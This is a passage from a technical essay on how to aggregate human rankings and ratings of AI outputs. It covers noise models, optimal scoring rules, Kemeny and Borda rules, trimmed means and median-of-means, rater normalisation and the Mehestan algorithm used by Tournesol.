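where q<sub>j</sub> is the output's quality and ε<sub>ij</sub> is noise. Every noise term is an independent draw from the same density f. Changing an output's quality moves the whole distribution of opinions about it up or down without changing its shape, which is why statisticians call this a location-shift model. With normal noise it is the Thurstone model. With Gumbel noise, which has a longer tail on the upper side, it is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to rankings. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) treats both as cases of one family, and Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, apply the same model to human feedback.

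Whether the noise is error or honest differences in taste, the difference in quality between two outputs equals the difference between their median opinions in the population, and also between their average opinions if those exist. The developer no longer has to choose between the average opinion, the typical opinion and a shared standard, because all three rank the outputs the same way.

The order-statistics theorem assumes that we expect the same from every output before seeing any ratings. In this model, that means setting all the qualities equal and recovering the noise in the raters' opinions. Here we want to estimate the quality despite the noise.

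### Deriving the points

The choice of points matters most when the outputs differ only slightly in quality, because almost any rule works when one output is far better than the rest. For small differences, the best points follow from the theory of rank tests, which statisticians developed to detect whether one group of measurements is slightly higher than another.

1. If all qualities are equal, each of the m! possible rankings is equally likely.
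2. Now raise output j's quality by a small amount q<sub>j</sub>. An opinion of x becomes f(x − q<sub>j</sub>)/f(x) times as likely as before, which is about 1 + q<sub>j</sub>ℓ(x), where ℓ(x) = −f′(x)/f(x). The function ℓ therefore measures how much evidence an opinion of x provides that the output is better.
3. A ranking hides x but shows the output's place. Let a<sub>k</sub> be the expected value of ℓ at the kth highest of m draws from f. The probability of a ranking is then about 1/m! times 1 plus the sum of q<sub>j</sub>a<sub>k</sub> over all outputs, where k is the place of output j.
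4. Raters are independent, so we multiply their probabilities. For small qualities, the result is proportional to 1 plus the sum of q<sub>j</sub>S<sub>j</sub>, where S<sub>j</sub> adds up the a<sub>k</sub> that output j earned from all raters.
5. If we had no reason to favour any output beforehand, the output with the largest S<sub>j</sub> now has the highest expected quality.

This is again a scoring rule, which gives a<sub>k</sub> points for kth place. The lecture notes *Testing* derive Hoeffding's formula, the exact version of step 3, and prove that these values give the most powerful rank test for a small shift between two groups. Quade (1979) describes the extension to many raters, in which each output gets a fixed number of points for its place in each rater's ranking and a test compares the totals.

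The function ℓ shows the effect of heavy tails. For normal noise, ℓ(x) is proportional to x, so an opinion twice as strong is twice as much evidence. For logistic noise, ℓ levels off. For Laplace noise, it is +1 above the centre and −1 below, so all that matters is which side of the centre an opinion is on. For Cauchy noise, it is 2x/(1 + x²), which peaks at x = 1 and then falls back towards zero. An opinion of 100 is exactly as much evidence as an opinion of 0.01, because almost all of the 100 must be noise.

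The Laplace points can be checked by hand. The highest of five opinions is above the centre unless all five are below it, so its expected ℓ is 31/32 − 1/32 = 30/32. The second highest is above the centre in 26 cases out of 32, so its expected ℓ is 26/32 − 6/32 = 20/32. By symmetry, the lowest has −30/32. When the points are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, second place gets (20 + 30)/(30 + 30) = 0.833. For logistic noise, ℓ is 2F − 1, where F is the share of the distribution below x. The expected shares below the five ordered opinions are equally spaced, so the best rule is exactly Borda.

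Uniform noise needs a separate argument because its density is flat in the middle and drops suddenly to zero at the ends. If one output moves up by a small amount δ on a scale from 0 to 1, its chance of first place among five rises from 0.2 to about 0.2 + δ, and its chance of last place falls to about 0.2 − δ. The other three chances change only by amounts of order δ² or smaller. For small δ, only first and last places therefore provide evidence of the shift, so the best-worst rule is optimal.

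### Opposite advice for the same tail

The table shows the second-place points for five outputs under the two targets. Third place always earns 0.5, and fourth place earns 1 minus the points for second. The last two columns show the panel of ten rescored with the points for quality. The raters in that panel are split over A, and all put B second or third.

| Opinions or noise | Second place, for the raters' own average | Second place, for quality | A | B |
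|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.75 | 0.5 | **7.50** | 5.00 |
| Normal | 0.713 | 0.713 | 6.44 | **6.49** |
| Logistic | 0.700 | 0.75 | 6.25 | **6.75** |
| Laplace | 0.680 | 0.833 | 5.83 | **7.33** |
| Student t, 2 degrees of freedom | 0.643 | 0.833 | 5.83 | **7.33** |
| Cauchy | 0.5, as the cap on opinions goes to infinity | 0.937 | 5.32 | **8.06** |

The two prescriptions agree for the normal distribution, because ℓ(x) is a multiple of the opinion only for that distribution. They differ more as the tails get heavier. The two targets also pick different winners on this panel in every row except the normal one. Under Cauchy opinions, the points for the raters' own average favour A, while the points for quality favour B by a wide margin because they give second place almost as much as first.

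The Laplace points for quality are the same as the points of binomial voting, which are also best for the average of two equal camps. In both cases, the calculation uses only whether each opinion lies above or below the centre.

With six or more outputs, the Cauchy calculation gives second place more points than first. With ten outputs, if first place earns 1 and last earns 0, second earns 1.28 and third earns 1.30. A small improvement changes an output's place only if it carries the output past the one just above it. Under Cauchy noise, the highest of ten opinions is usually far above the second highest, so a slightly better output seldom rises from second place to first but more often rises from third to second. An improvement of 0.01 units raises an output's chance of first place by about 0.045 percentage points and its chance of second place by about 0.070 percentage points.

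One-sided tails also reverse the earlier advice. A long upper tail moves the points for the raters' own average towards plurality. But under Gumbel noise, which has a long upper tail, the points for quality are 1, 0.88, 0.72, 0.48 and 0, with the biggest step between fourth and last place. A first place may come from one rater's unusually high error, but a last place is less likely to happen by chance because the noise has a short lower tail.

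When raters' noise differs in width, the two cases also call for opposite adjustments. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* gives each rater a separate noise level in its Thurstone example. If we know that one rater's noise is three times as wide as another's, we divide that rater's points by three under the derivation above. To estimate the raters' own average, we would instead multiply them by three, because the gaps between that rater's opinions are three times as large.

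### What do the wrong points cost?

When the target is quality, the wrong points usually still identify the best output, but they require more raters. Whatever the shape of the noise, a better output is more likely than a worse one to be in a rater's top place, top two places, top three and so on. Any scoring rule whose points never increase from best place to worst, and aren't all equal, will therefore find the best output if the panel is large enough. When the target is the raters' own average, the wrong points can keep leading to the wrong output however many raters there are.

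We can measure the loss with Pitman efficiency, which compares how many raters two methods need to detect the same small difference equally well. For scoring rules, it is the squared correlation between a rule's points and the best points. The table gives the values for five outputs.

| Noise | Borda | Best-worst | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 80% | 100% | 63% |
| Normal | 99.6% | 85% | 53% |
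| Logistic | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Laplace | 98% | 69% | 43% |
| Cauchy | 94% | 57% | 35% |

Under Cauchy noise, a developer needs about 7% more raters with Borda than with the best points, 76% more with the best-worst rule, and almost three times as many with plurality. Borda is therefore a safe choice for quality unless the noise has sharp limits, as in the uniform case.

Rankings also lose less information here than when the target is the raters' own average. A ranking of five outputs keeps 80% of the information that exact opinions contain about quality if the noise is normal, and 54% if it is Cauchy. Averaging exact Cauchy opinions would be much worse, because adding raters doesn't make the average more precise.

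Quade's test can show whether the totals differ by more than chance would produce. Its statistic, W, is the sum of the squared differences between each output's total and the average total, scaled so that its distribution is known for large panels. For the panel of ten and the Cauchy points, W is about 6. If all five outputs were equally good, W would be at least that large about one time in five. The totals are therefore weak evidence that the outputs differ in quality, even though B leads A by 8.06 to 5.32.

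### Why the Cauchy points fail when differences are large

The derivation assumes that the outputs are nearly equal, and with Cauchy noise the resulting points can pick the wrong winner when the outputs clearly differ. Suppose every rater ranks A first and B second among ten outputs. A earns 1 point per rater and B earns 1.28, so B wins. The location-shift model would put A ahead, because under that model a rater is more likely than not to prefer the better of two outputs.

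*Testing* describes the same problem in a simpler case. The best test for a very small shift in Cauchy data adds up 2x/(1 + x²) over the observations. As the true shift grows without limit, each observation contributes almost nothing, and the test's chance of detecting the shift falls to zero. A developer with more than five outputs should therefore either make sure that no lower place earns more points than a higher one, or estimate the qualities from the full likelihood instead of using fixed points.

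The problem can't arise if the logarithm of the noise density is concave, as it is for normal, logistic, Laplace and Gumbel noise. Then ℓ never decreases, so a higher place never gets fewer points than a lower one. Alovisetti and colleagues assume this kind of noise, and their method requires only an upper limit V on its variance, not knowledge of its exact shape. The number of full rankings needed grows roughly as V divided by the square of a tolerance, where only pairs of outputs whose qualities differ by less than the tolerance may be misordered. The assumption excludes the Cauchy and t distributions, so the guarantee doesn't cover the heavy tails discussed here.

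### When a strong opinion belongs to one output

The location-shift model requires the distribution of opinions to have the same shape for every output. This is plausible if the extremes come from slips with the slider, since raters can slip on any output, but much less plausible if a minority of raters has a strong opinion about one particular output.

Suppose everyone values the plain toast at 1, while 95% of people value the joke about the groom at 2 and the other 5% find it insulting. If the offended people value the joke at −10, its average is 1.4 and the joke is better. If they value it at −20, its average is 0.9 and the toast is better. The tail decides which output is better here, but the location-shift model can't represent this because it treats the tail as common to both outputs, so the tail cancels when we compare them.

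The panel of ten raises the same difficulty. Suppose it represents the population accurately, and the people who rank A fourth value it at −1, while everyone values B at 0.8. If A's admirers value it at 2, its population average is 0.5, so B is better. If they value it at 20, its average is 9.5, so A is far better. In both cases, B scores higher with the Cauchy points for quality, and A scores higher with the t points for the raters' own average. More raters wouldn't help, and no rule based on rankings can get both cases right.

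The panel is also some evidence against the model, because opinions of A seem much more spread out than opinions of B. If all outputs had the same noise, a small quality advantage would make B slightly more likely to come first, rather than concentrate it in second and third place. A developer can check for this pattern before trusting points that discount extremes, but this takes many raters for each output, because the shape of a distribution is hard to judge from a few rankings.

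The best points also depend on how quality enters the model. Suppose opinions are positive and follow an exponential distribution. If quality adds to them, the best rule for five outputs is veto, which gives 1 point to every place except the last, because the distribution has a sharp lower limit and a better output is less likely to be at the bottom. If quality multiplies them, *Testing* gives the expected exponential order statistics as the best points, which rescale to 1, 0.52, 0.28, 0.12 and 0. These are the same as the points for the raters' own average. First place is strong evidence of quality in this case because a better output produces longer tails.

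*When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) recommends choosing the tail first and then a ranking model to fit it. For power-law tails, it pairs multiplicative quality with Fréchet noise, which is heavy-tailed and whose logarithm has a Gumbel distribution. Taking logarithms doesn't change anyone's ranking, so the result is the Plackett–Luce model again. For small quality differences, second place earns 0.88 whatever the tail index, because the index only changes the width of the Gumbel noise. So a heavy tail alone doesn't determine the points for quality, and a developer must also judge whether higher quality shifts opinions or stretches them.

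### Condorcet, Mallows and Kemeny

The idea that votes are noisy reports of a truth is much older than rank tests. In 1785, Condorcet proposed that there is a correct ranking and that each voter orders each pair of alternatives correctly with the same probability p > 1/2. If a voter's choices form a cycle, the voter starts again. *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) notes that researchers now usually call this the Mallows model.

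The Kendall tau distance d between two rankings is the number of pairs they put in opposite orders. A voter then reports a ranking at distance d from the truth with probability proportional to φ<sup>d</sup>, where φ = (1 − p)/p. For independent voters, we multiply these probabilities, which adds the distances in the exponent. Since φ is less than 1, the most likely true ranking is the one with the smallest total distance from the voters' rankings. Kemeny's rule selects this ranking.

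For the five wedding toasts, the Kemeny ranking is A, B, C, D, E. It differs from the raters' preferences in 15 of 50 pairwise comparisons, the fewest possible, because a majority of raters prefers the higher-ranked toast in every pair. The joke comes first even though two of the five raters put it last. Borda puts the plain toast first using the same rankings.

The Mallows model has no tail in the sense used here, because it counts reversed pairs and doesn't represent how strongly a rater feels. It also treats all disagreement as error.

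Several recent methods for evaluating AI systems use these tools. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) ranks AI agents by treating each task as a voter. In simulations with φ = 0.3, which means p is about 0.77, Kemeny's rule recovered the true ranking every time. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) fits a Mallows model to 15,000 judge rankings of five language models and finds the same consensus ranking in all 1,000 random resamples of the data. The judges' consensus is therefore stable, but it could still reflect a bias they share.

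Caragiannis and colleagues also study how many votes a rule needs to recover the complete true ranking under Mallows noise. Kemeny's rule needs the fewest. For every rule that follows the pairwise majorities when they form a consistent ranking, the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, but for plurality it grows exponentially. Plurality needs so many because it must rank even the worst alternatives by first-place votes, which they almost never receive. A developer who only wants the best output doesn't face that difficulty.

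### Borda under heavy noise

The top output in the most likely ranking isn't always the output most likely to be best. The probability that an output is best is the sum of the probabilities of all rankings that put it first. An output can come first in many moderately likely rankings without coming first in the single most likely one.

Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, prove that Borda finds the output most likely to be best when the noise is high enough. High noise means φ = 1 − ε with ε very small, so φ<sup>d</sup> is about 1 − εd. When this is summed over all possible true rankings with output j first, any pair that doesn't include j appears in each order equally often, so these pairs contribute the same total regardless of the raters' votes. The totals for different outputs therefore differ only in how often raters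 preferred each output to its rivals, which is its Borda score. Young had already proved this for a single winner, and Procaccia and colleagues extend it to other kinds of noise and to sets of several outputs.

In the wedding toast example, the output most likely to be truly best under the Mallows model is the joke if raters order each pair correctly with a probability above about 0.61, and the plain toast if the probability is lower. Very reliable raters would rarely reverse the true order, so the majority ranking is probably close to the truth. With less reliable raters, the joke's two last-place rankings are harder to dismiss, because many different true rankings remain plausible and few of them put the joke first.

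The proof covers only extremely noisy votes. For five raters and five outputs, it requires ε below 2<sup>−50</sup>, while the toast example switches to Borda's winner at an ε of about 0.36. Simulations suggest that the result is useful well beyond the proven range. With ten alternatives, ten voters and p = 0.55, Procaccia and colleagues found that Borda beat Kemeny's rule, plurality and several others by a wide margin, and did almost as well as the best possible method. At p = 0.6 its lead was smaller because most of the rules did well.

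Procaccia and colleagues began with EteRNA, an online game in which thousands of players design RNA molecules and a laboratory can test only a few of the designs. Players voted by naming several favourites. The researchers show that, under high noise, choosing the designs with the highest Borda scores gives the best chance of including the best one. If the laboratory also wanted the top designs in the right order, the best method would subtract points for disagreements within the chosen list. This method is equivalent to Borda when the list contains one design and to Kemeny's rule when it contains all of them.

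The high-noise result agrees with the rank-test points for logistic noise, which are also exactly Borda. Because the Mallows and location-shift models describe errors quite differently, this agreement supports Borda better than either derivation alone. However, both models treat disagreement as noise around one common order.

### Errors in predicting real disagreements

Sometimes raters really do disagree and the errors come from elsewhere. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) studies systems that learn a model of each person's preferences and then hold a vote among the models. Its example is a food charity that must decide which organisation receives each donation. The researchers collected about 100 pairwise choices from each stakeholder, and the models predicted about 90% of such choices correctly.

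Kahng and colleagues assume that each person has a true ranking and that the predicted ranking follows a Mallows model around it. They prove that if one alternative's true Borda score is ahead of another's by a moderate margin per voter, the chance that prediction errors reverse the two falls exponentially with the number of voters. But they also construct a case where the true majorities are substantial, yet any rule that follows pairwise majorities is likely to reverse a pair after the errors.

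The difference arises because the two kinds of rule respond differently to small changes. Borda adds up ranking positions, so one wrong prediction changes a total only slightly, and errors across voters tend to cancel. A majority rule depends only on which side of 50% a pair falls on, and prediction errors for many voters at once can push a pair across that line.

The theorem compares Borda on the predictions with Borda on the true rankings, so it shows that Borda's answer is stable but not that it is right. A rule that always chose the same organisation would be perfectly stable too. Kahng and colleagues therefore offer a reason to prefer Borda only if we would already accept its answer on the true rankings.

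### When the form of the noise is unknown

Maximum likelihood alone can't choose between scoring rules. For any set of points, if the probability of a rater's ranking is proportional to e raised to the points that the truly best output earns in it, then the most likely best output is the one with the highest total. Every scoring rule is therefore a maximum likelihood rule for some kind of noise, and justifying one this way requires justifying its noise model. Some other voting rules don't qualify under any noise model with independent votes. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) cites a proof by Conitzer and Sandholm that this is true of any rule under which two groups can agree on a result that their combined vote rejects.

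One response is to look for a rule that works under almost any noise. In *Modal Ranking*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah assume only that rankings become less likely as they get further from the truth, under some distance measure that need not be known. They prove that, within a family that includes most well-known rules, choosing the most common complete ranking is the only rule that always finds the true ranking as the number of voters grows without limit.

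The true ranking is at distance zero from itself, so it is the most common report under every such noise model. Any rule that also gives weight to near misses can go wrong if the noise distributes them unevenly. But ignoring near misses discards most of the data. Among the five toast rankings, raters 1 and 3 happen to give the same one, so the modal rule returns it and ignores the other three raters. Five outputs have 120 possible rankings and ten have 3,628,800, so with ten outputs even a panel of thousands might not contain the same ranking twice.

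## When do trimming and medians help?

Scoring rules combine raters' rankings of outputs. When raters give numerical scores instead, developers usually take the mean score for each output. One rater can shift the mean a long way if the scale allows extreme scores. The median and the trimmed mean limit that influence. They work well when opinions are symmetric and heavy-tailed, but they can pick the wrong output when a few people have good reason to feel strongly.

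### Five summaries of the same ratings

Suppose nine people rate the plain wedding toast on an open-ended scale, and their ratings, in order of arrival, are 2, 7, 0, 3, −40, 1, 4, 2 and 3. The last column of the table shows how many extreme ratings it would take to move each summary as far as we like.

| Summary | Calculation | Result | Wild ratings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add all nine ratings and divide by nine | −2 | 1 |
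| Median | Sort the ratings and take the fifth | 2 | 5 |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the lowest and highest, then average the other seven | 2.14 | 2 |
| Midrange | Average the lowest and highest | −16.5 | 1 |
| Median-of-means | Average each successive group of three (3, −12 and 3), then take the median | 3 | 2 |

The breakdown point is the last column as a share of the panel. In a large panel it is practically 0 for the mean and the midrange, 50% for the median, and 5% for a trimmed mean that drops 5% of ratings at each end. For median-of-means with m ratings in each group, it is about 1/(2m), because one wild rating ruins a group's average, and the median of these averages fails once about half of them are ruined.

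Breakdown points matter less on a bounded scale. One rater among 100 can move the mean of a 0-to-100 slider by at most 1 point. The median can be less stable than the mean on such a scale. If 51 raters give 0 and 50 give 100, the median is 0. If one rater then switches from 0 to 100, the median becomes 100, while the mean only moves from 49.5 to 50.5.

### How much precision does each summary lose or gain?

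If opinions are symmetric around a centre and have a finite mean, the mean, the median and the trimmed mean all estimate that centre, so we can compare them by efficiency. The efficiency of the median or trimmed mean is the mean's variance across repeated panels divided by that summary's variance. If opinions are normally distributed, the median's efficiency is 0.64, so the median of 100 ratings is about as precise as the mean of 64.

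In large panels, the median's efficiency relative to the mean is 4f(0)²σ², where f(0) is the density of opinions at the centre and σ² is their variance. The median therefore does better when many opinions lie close to the centre but the overall spread is large. For Laplace opinions with scale 1, f(0) = 1/2 and σ² = 2, so the median is twice as efficient as the mean. For t distributions, Cook (2009), in *Example of efficiency for mean vs. median*, reports that the median is more efficient below 4.68 degrees of freedom and the mean is more efficient above.

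The table gives each estimator's efficiency relative to the mean for large panels. In the second column, 95% of ratings have normal errors and the other 5% have errors ten times as wide, as careless raters might produce.

| Summary | Normal | Normal with 5% careless | Laplace | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% trimmed at each end | 0.97 | 4.8 | 1.21 | 1.70 |
| 10% trimmed at each end | 0.94 | 4.8 | 1.34 | 1.86 |
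| 25% trimmed at each end | 0.84 | 4.5 | 1.63 | 1.97 |
| Median | 0.64 | 3.5 | 2.00 | 1.62 |

Light trimming loses 3% to 6% of the precision if opinions are normal and gains a lot if they aren't. The median does best only for Laplace opinions, whose density has a sharp peak. Oosterhoff (1994) shows more generally, in *Trimmed mean or sample median?*, that trimmed means beat medians for symmetric errors unless the distribution is sharply peaked at the centre. *A Measure Of Relative Efficiency For Location Of A Single Sample* compares summaries on seven datasets from education and psychology. Light trimming gave narrower confidence intervals than heavy trimming, and Huber estimators, which keep extreme values but limit their influence, gave narrower ones still.

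The midrange is useful only when opinions have sharp limits. With 100 raters, its variance is about one seventeenth of the mean's if opinions are uniformly distributed, but about nine times the mean's if they are normally distributed. Adding raters barely improves the midrange when opinions follow a Laplace distribution, and makes it worse when they follow a t distribution. The best-worst rule has a similar strength and weakness when the target is quality.

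### When a few people have most at stake

If opinions are skewed, the mean, median and trimmed mean estimate different quantities. For example, if opinions follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.5 and a minimum of 1, the population mean is 3, but the median is 1.59, and a mean with 5% trimmed at each end converges to 2.05. Adding raters makes the sample median and trimmed mean more precise, but doesn't move them toward 3.

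If opinions about every output had the same skewed shape, the error from trimming or taking the median would cancel in comparisons. It matters when one output has a tail that the other lacks. Suppose 95 raters give output A +1 and five give it −40, while all 100 give output B 0. A's mean is (95 − 200)/100 = −1.05, so B wins. Trimming 5% at each end removes all five objections and five of the favourable ratings, which leaves A with a mean of +1, so A wins. A's median is also +1.

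Trimming also changes how many objections it takes to reject the output. The mean rejects it once three of the 100 raters object, the 5% trimmed mean once eight do, and the median once 50 do. If the target is the panel's own average opinion, three is the correct threshold and the other two are wrong. If the panel is a sample from a larger population, the conclusion is less certain. The population mean is negative when more than 1 in 41 people object. If exactly 1 in 41 objected, a panel of 100 would include five or more objectors about 10% of the time. Five objectors are therefore fairly good evidence against the output, and trimming discards that evidence.

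A bounded scale can have the same effect as trimming, because it limits how strong an objection raters can record. If the 95 contented raters put the output at 60 on a 0-to-100 slider, the five objectors put it at 0, and everyone puts the rival at 50, the output wins with a mean of 57.

### Can median-of-means keep the original target?

Median-of-means reduces the influence of extreme ratings while still estimating the mean. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) gives a short proof for any distribution with a finite variance σ².

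1. Divide n ratings at random into k groups of m. By Chebyshev's inequality, each group's average is within 2σ/√m of the true mean with probability at least 3/4.
2. The median of the group averages can miss by more than that only if at least half the groups do.
3. When each group misses with probability at most 1/4, the chance that half of them miss is at most e<sup>−k/8</sup>.

With about 8 ln(1/δ) groups, the error of median-of-means is at most σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. If we assume only finite variance, the corresponding bound for the ordinary mean is σ/√(nδ). At a 5% chance of failure, the mean has the smaller bound, 4.5σ/√n against 9.8σ/√n. At 1 in 10,000, median-of-means has the smaller bound, 17σ/√n against 100σ/√n. A developer who scores thousands of outputs and keeps the highest needs a bound that holds with a very small chance of failure, because an output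 whose score was raised by an extreme rating is likely to be among those kept.

Median-of-means is usually less precise than the mean. If the number of groups grows more slowly than √n and opinions have a finite third moment, its variance in large panels is π/2 times the mean's, which is again an efficiency of 0.64. When the variance of opinions is infinite, median-of-means makes very large errors rarer, but its error doesn't shrink at a faster rate than the mean's as raters are added.

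The groups also have to be large enough that a typical one includes someone from the minority. In a panel of 100, median-of-means with many small groups behaves in practice like an ordinary median. With the 95 contented raters and five objectors, dividing the panel into five groups of 20 gives −1.05 in 92% of random splits and +1 in the rest. Dividing it into 20 groups of five always gives +1, because five objectors can affect at most five groups. For a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 24 groups, which would also miss the objection. The formula's guarantee still holds, but only because it allows an error of almost 9 units here.

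A trimmed mean can also still estimate the mean if the trimmed share shrinks as the panel grows. Lugosi and Mendelson analyse a version that uses half the ratings to set an upper and a lower cutoff. It then moves any rating in the other half that falls outside the cutoffs to the nearest cutoff, and averages that half. For a 5% chance of failure, the cutoffs exclude about 2.7% of ratings at each end with 2,000 ratings and 0.27% with 20,000. When people trim a fixed 5% or 10%, as is common, the share doesn't shrink in this way.

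### Trimming ranks

Developers can also trim when they have only rankings. *Voting with Rank Dependent Scoring Rules* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) describes a method that converts each voter's ranking into points, sorts the points each option received, and weights them by their position in the sorted list. Equal weights give an ordinary scoring rule. If the highest and lowest points get zero weight, the result is the method long used to judge diving and skating.

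In their example, four travellers rank six restaurants. On the unscaled Borda scale of 5 to 0, the three leading restaurants receive these points.

| Restaurant | Points, sorted | Total | Average after dropping highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3, 3, 3, 5 | **14** | 3 |
| b | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 13 | 3.5 |
| c | 0, 4, 4, 4 | 12 | **4** |

Restaurant c moves from third to first because trimming drops the score from the traveller who put it last. With four travellers, dropping one score at each end is a 25% trim, and the low score it drops is a quarter of the panel's opinion of c.

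Trimming helps less with rankings than with open-ended ratings. Rankings already remove differences in intensity, so dropping the lowest score only removes a dissenting view.

Trimming also doesn't help when a panel is split into two camps. The earlier panel of ten was evenly split over output A. Dropping each output's highest and lowest score leaves A's average Borda score at 0.625 and raises B's from 0.675 to 0.6875. B wins with or without trimming because neither camp is small enough to trim away.

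The number of scores dropped at each end should be a fixed share of the panel size. Goldsmith and colleagues give an example with three voters in which dropping one score at each end elects candidate b. If two more people join each voter and share that voter's ranking, the same rule elects candidate a, although the balance of opinion hasn't changed. Dropping a third of the scores at each end would elect candidate b both times.

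The same family also contains rules that give *more* weight to an option's worst scores. In another of their examples, options a, b and c tie under Borda with points of (1, 1, 3), (1, 2, 2) and (0, 2, 3). Weighting each option's scores by 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, from lowest to highest, breaks the tie in favour of b, which has the most even support. A developer worried about badly hurting a few people would choose weights like these instead of trimming.

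### Should each rater's scores be put on the same scale?

Developers often standardise ratings before pooling them, by subtracting each rater's average score and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. This removes differences in how generous raters are and how much of the scale they use. It makes ratings more comparable when a wide spread only reflects a habit of using the whole slider, but if the spread reflects stronger feelings and the target is the panel's average opinion, standardising removes part of what the developer wanted to measure.

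With short slates, standardising also hides heavy tails within one rater's opinions. Suppose a rater scores four toasts at 1 each and the joke at −20. The standardised scores are 0.5 for each toast and −2 for the joke, and they would be the same if the rater had given the joke 0.9. In a slate of m outputs, no standardised score can be further from zero than √(m − 1), which is 2 for five outputs.

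The opposite problem affects raters who hardly care. Scores of 50, 51, 50, 49 and 50 become 0, 1.58, 0, −1.58 and 0, so a 1-point difference looks like a strong opinion. Estimating each rater's spread from many slates reduces both problems. With 101 ratings, the limit rises to 10.

Subtracting each rater's average can also distort scores when raters see different outputs. A rater who happens to see only excellent answers will have a high average, and subtracting it makes those answers look ordinary. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, prove that when each rater has scored only some of the outputs, no reasonable method that normalises each rater's scores separately can always recover preferences that all raters share.

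The paper's example has four outputs, which everyone agrees are worth −2, −1, 1 and 2. One group of raters sees the first three and gives them −3, −2 and 0. The other sees the last three and gives them 0, 4 and 6. If we rescale each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1, the first group's become 0, 0.33 and 1, and the second group's become 0, 0.67 and 1. If the first group is larger, the median score of the third output is 1, so it ties with the fourth, even though everyone considers the fourth better.

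### Mehestan

Allouah and colleagues propose Mehestan, an algorithm that uses the outputs raters have in common to put their ratings on one scale. If the two groups in the example are large and equal in size, it works as follows.

1. Rescale each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1, as above.
2. For each two raters, find pairs of outputs that both scored and told apart, and compare the sizes of the gaps. The average ratio determines how much to stretch each rater's scores. Here both groups put a gap of 0.67 between the second and third outputs, so nobody's scores need stretching.
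3. Compare the levels of the scores for shared outputs. The first group's are 0.33 higher, so the algorithm lowers them by 0.17 and raises the second group's by 0.17.
4. Pool the adjusted scores for each output. The groups now agree, and the results are −0.17, 0.17, 0.83 and 1.17. The gaps are in the ratio 1:2:1, the same as for the true values.

Mehestan must also withstand dishonest raters. Its resilience condition is that removing any one rater changes no output's score by more than a chosen limit L, so F colluding raters can shift a score by at most F × L. Neither the mean nor the median meets this condition, because both return a lone rater's rating unchanged. With thousands of outputs, some will have very few ratings.

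The last step therefore uses a "quadratically regularised median", the value z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ |z − x<sub>i</sub>|

where the x<sub>i</sub> are the adjusted ratings. Each rater pulls z towards their rating with the same force however far away it is, while the first term pulls z back towards 0 more strongly the further it moves. With L = 0.1, a lone rater can move a score from 0 to 0.1 at most. With many raters the first term hardly matters and the result is close to the ordinary median.

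Steps 2 and 3 use a different rule, which also meets the resilience condition but becomes the ordinary mean in large panels. It moves values outside a window around the regularised median to the window's nearest edge, then takes the average. The window's half-width is L/4 times the number of raters, so it widens as raters join. If we apply this rule directly to the panel with 5% objectors, with L = 0.1 and 100 raters, the window's lower edge is −1.5 and the result is 0.875, so the output still beats its rival. With 800 raters in the same proportions, the result is 0. With 1,640 or more, the window includes −40 and the result is the full mean, −1.05. The rule limits each rater's influence but lets a minority's strong objections change the result in a large enough panel. Mehestan doesn't use it for the final pooling, so the 5% would still lose there.

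The guarantee for shared preferences can require a very large panel. It applies when, for every two raters, there is at least one pair of outputs that both have told apart, and when each output has at least (8/L)(D/d)² ratings, where D is the largest difference in value between any two outputs and d is the smallest nonzero difference. For the four outputs with L = 0.1, that is 1,280 ratings each. Heavy tails make the requirement much larger, because one output far from the rest increases D, and the number of ratings needed grows with D².

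Fewer raters were enough in simulations with 150 voters and 300 alternatives. Mehestan recovered the shared values well when voters had scored enough alternatives. When they had scored very few, rescaling each voter separately and taking medians worked better, because too few voters had scored the same alternatives. Setting L to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly with honest voters and protected much better against malicious ones than setting no limit. The simulated honest voters all had the same underlying preferences, with normally distributed values, so the simulations didn't test heavy tails or real disagreement.

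Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos by how widely they should be recommended, has used an adapted version since September 2023. This version skips the first step and calibrates everyone against the 100 most active users who meet a minimum level of trust. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) reports that more than 10,000 users had made over 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos.

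After scaling, the scores were very heavy-tailed, and many were more than 30 standard deviations from the mean. The scaling itself may have caused some of this, since dividing by small, noisy gaps can produce extreme scores even when opinions are mild. Because the standard deviation depends too much on the extremes, the developers chose a unit of measurement that fits 90% of the scores.

Tournesol also replaces the median with a regularised version of the 20% quantile, the score that a fifth of users fall below. This favours videos that nearly everybody rates well over videos that half the users love and half hate. When Hoang and colleagues varied the quantile on 484 frequently compared videos, the videos that fell furthest in the ranking were political or about divisive subjects such as eating meat. A 20% quantile gives a large minority nearly a veto, but the output with 5% objectors would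 still score +1.

### Mistakes, manipulation and minorities

Trimming is a good idea if careless raters give extreme ratings, as the efficiency table shows. But in a large panel, careless raters seldom change which output wins if their errors affect all outputs in the same way. If 5% of raters read a 0-to-100 slider upside down, an output that would otherwise average q averages 0.9q + 5, so the order of the outputs doesn't change. Errors do more harm when they mainly affect one output, such as when its image fails to load for some raters.

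Trimming also makes dishonest ratings less effective. Goldsmith and colleagues resampled panels of ten judges from figure skating competitions in 1998 and checked whether one judge could get a better result by misreporting a ranking. Under Borda, this was possible in about 33% of the panels they kept. Dropping each skater's highest and lowest scores reduced that to about 5%. Trimming is less effective against groups of dishonest raters. The LIBOR interest rate was the average of 18 banks' estimates after the four highest and four lowest were dropped, and banks still manipulated it.

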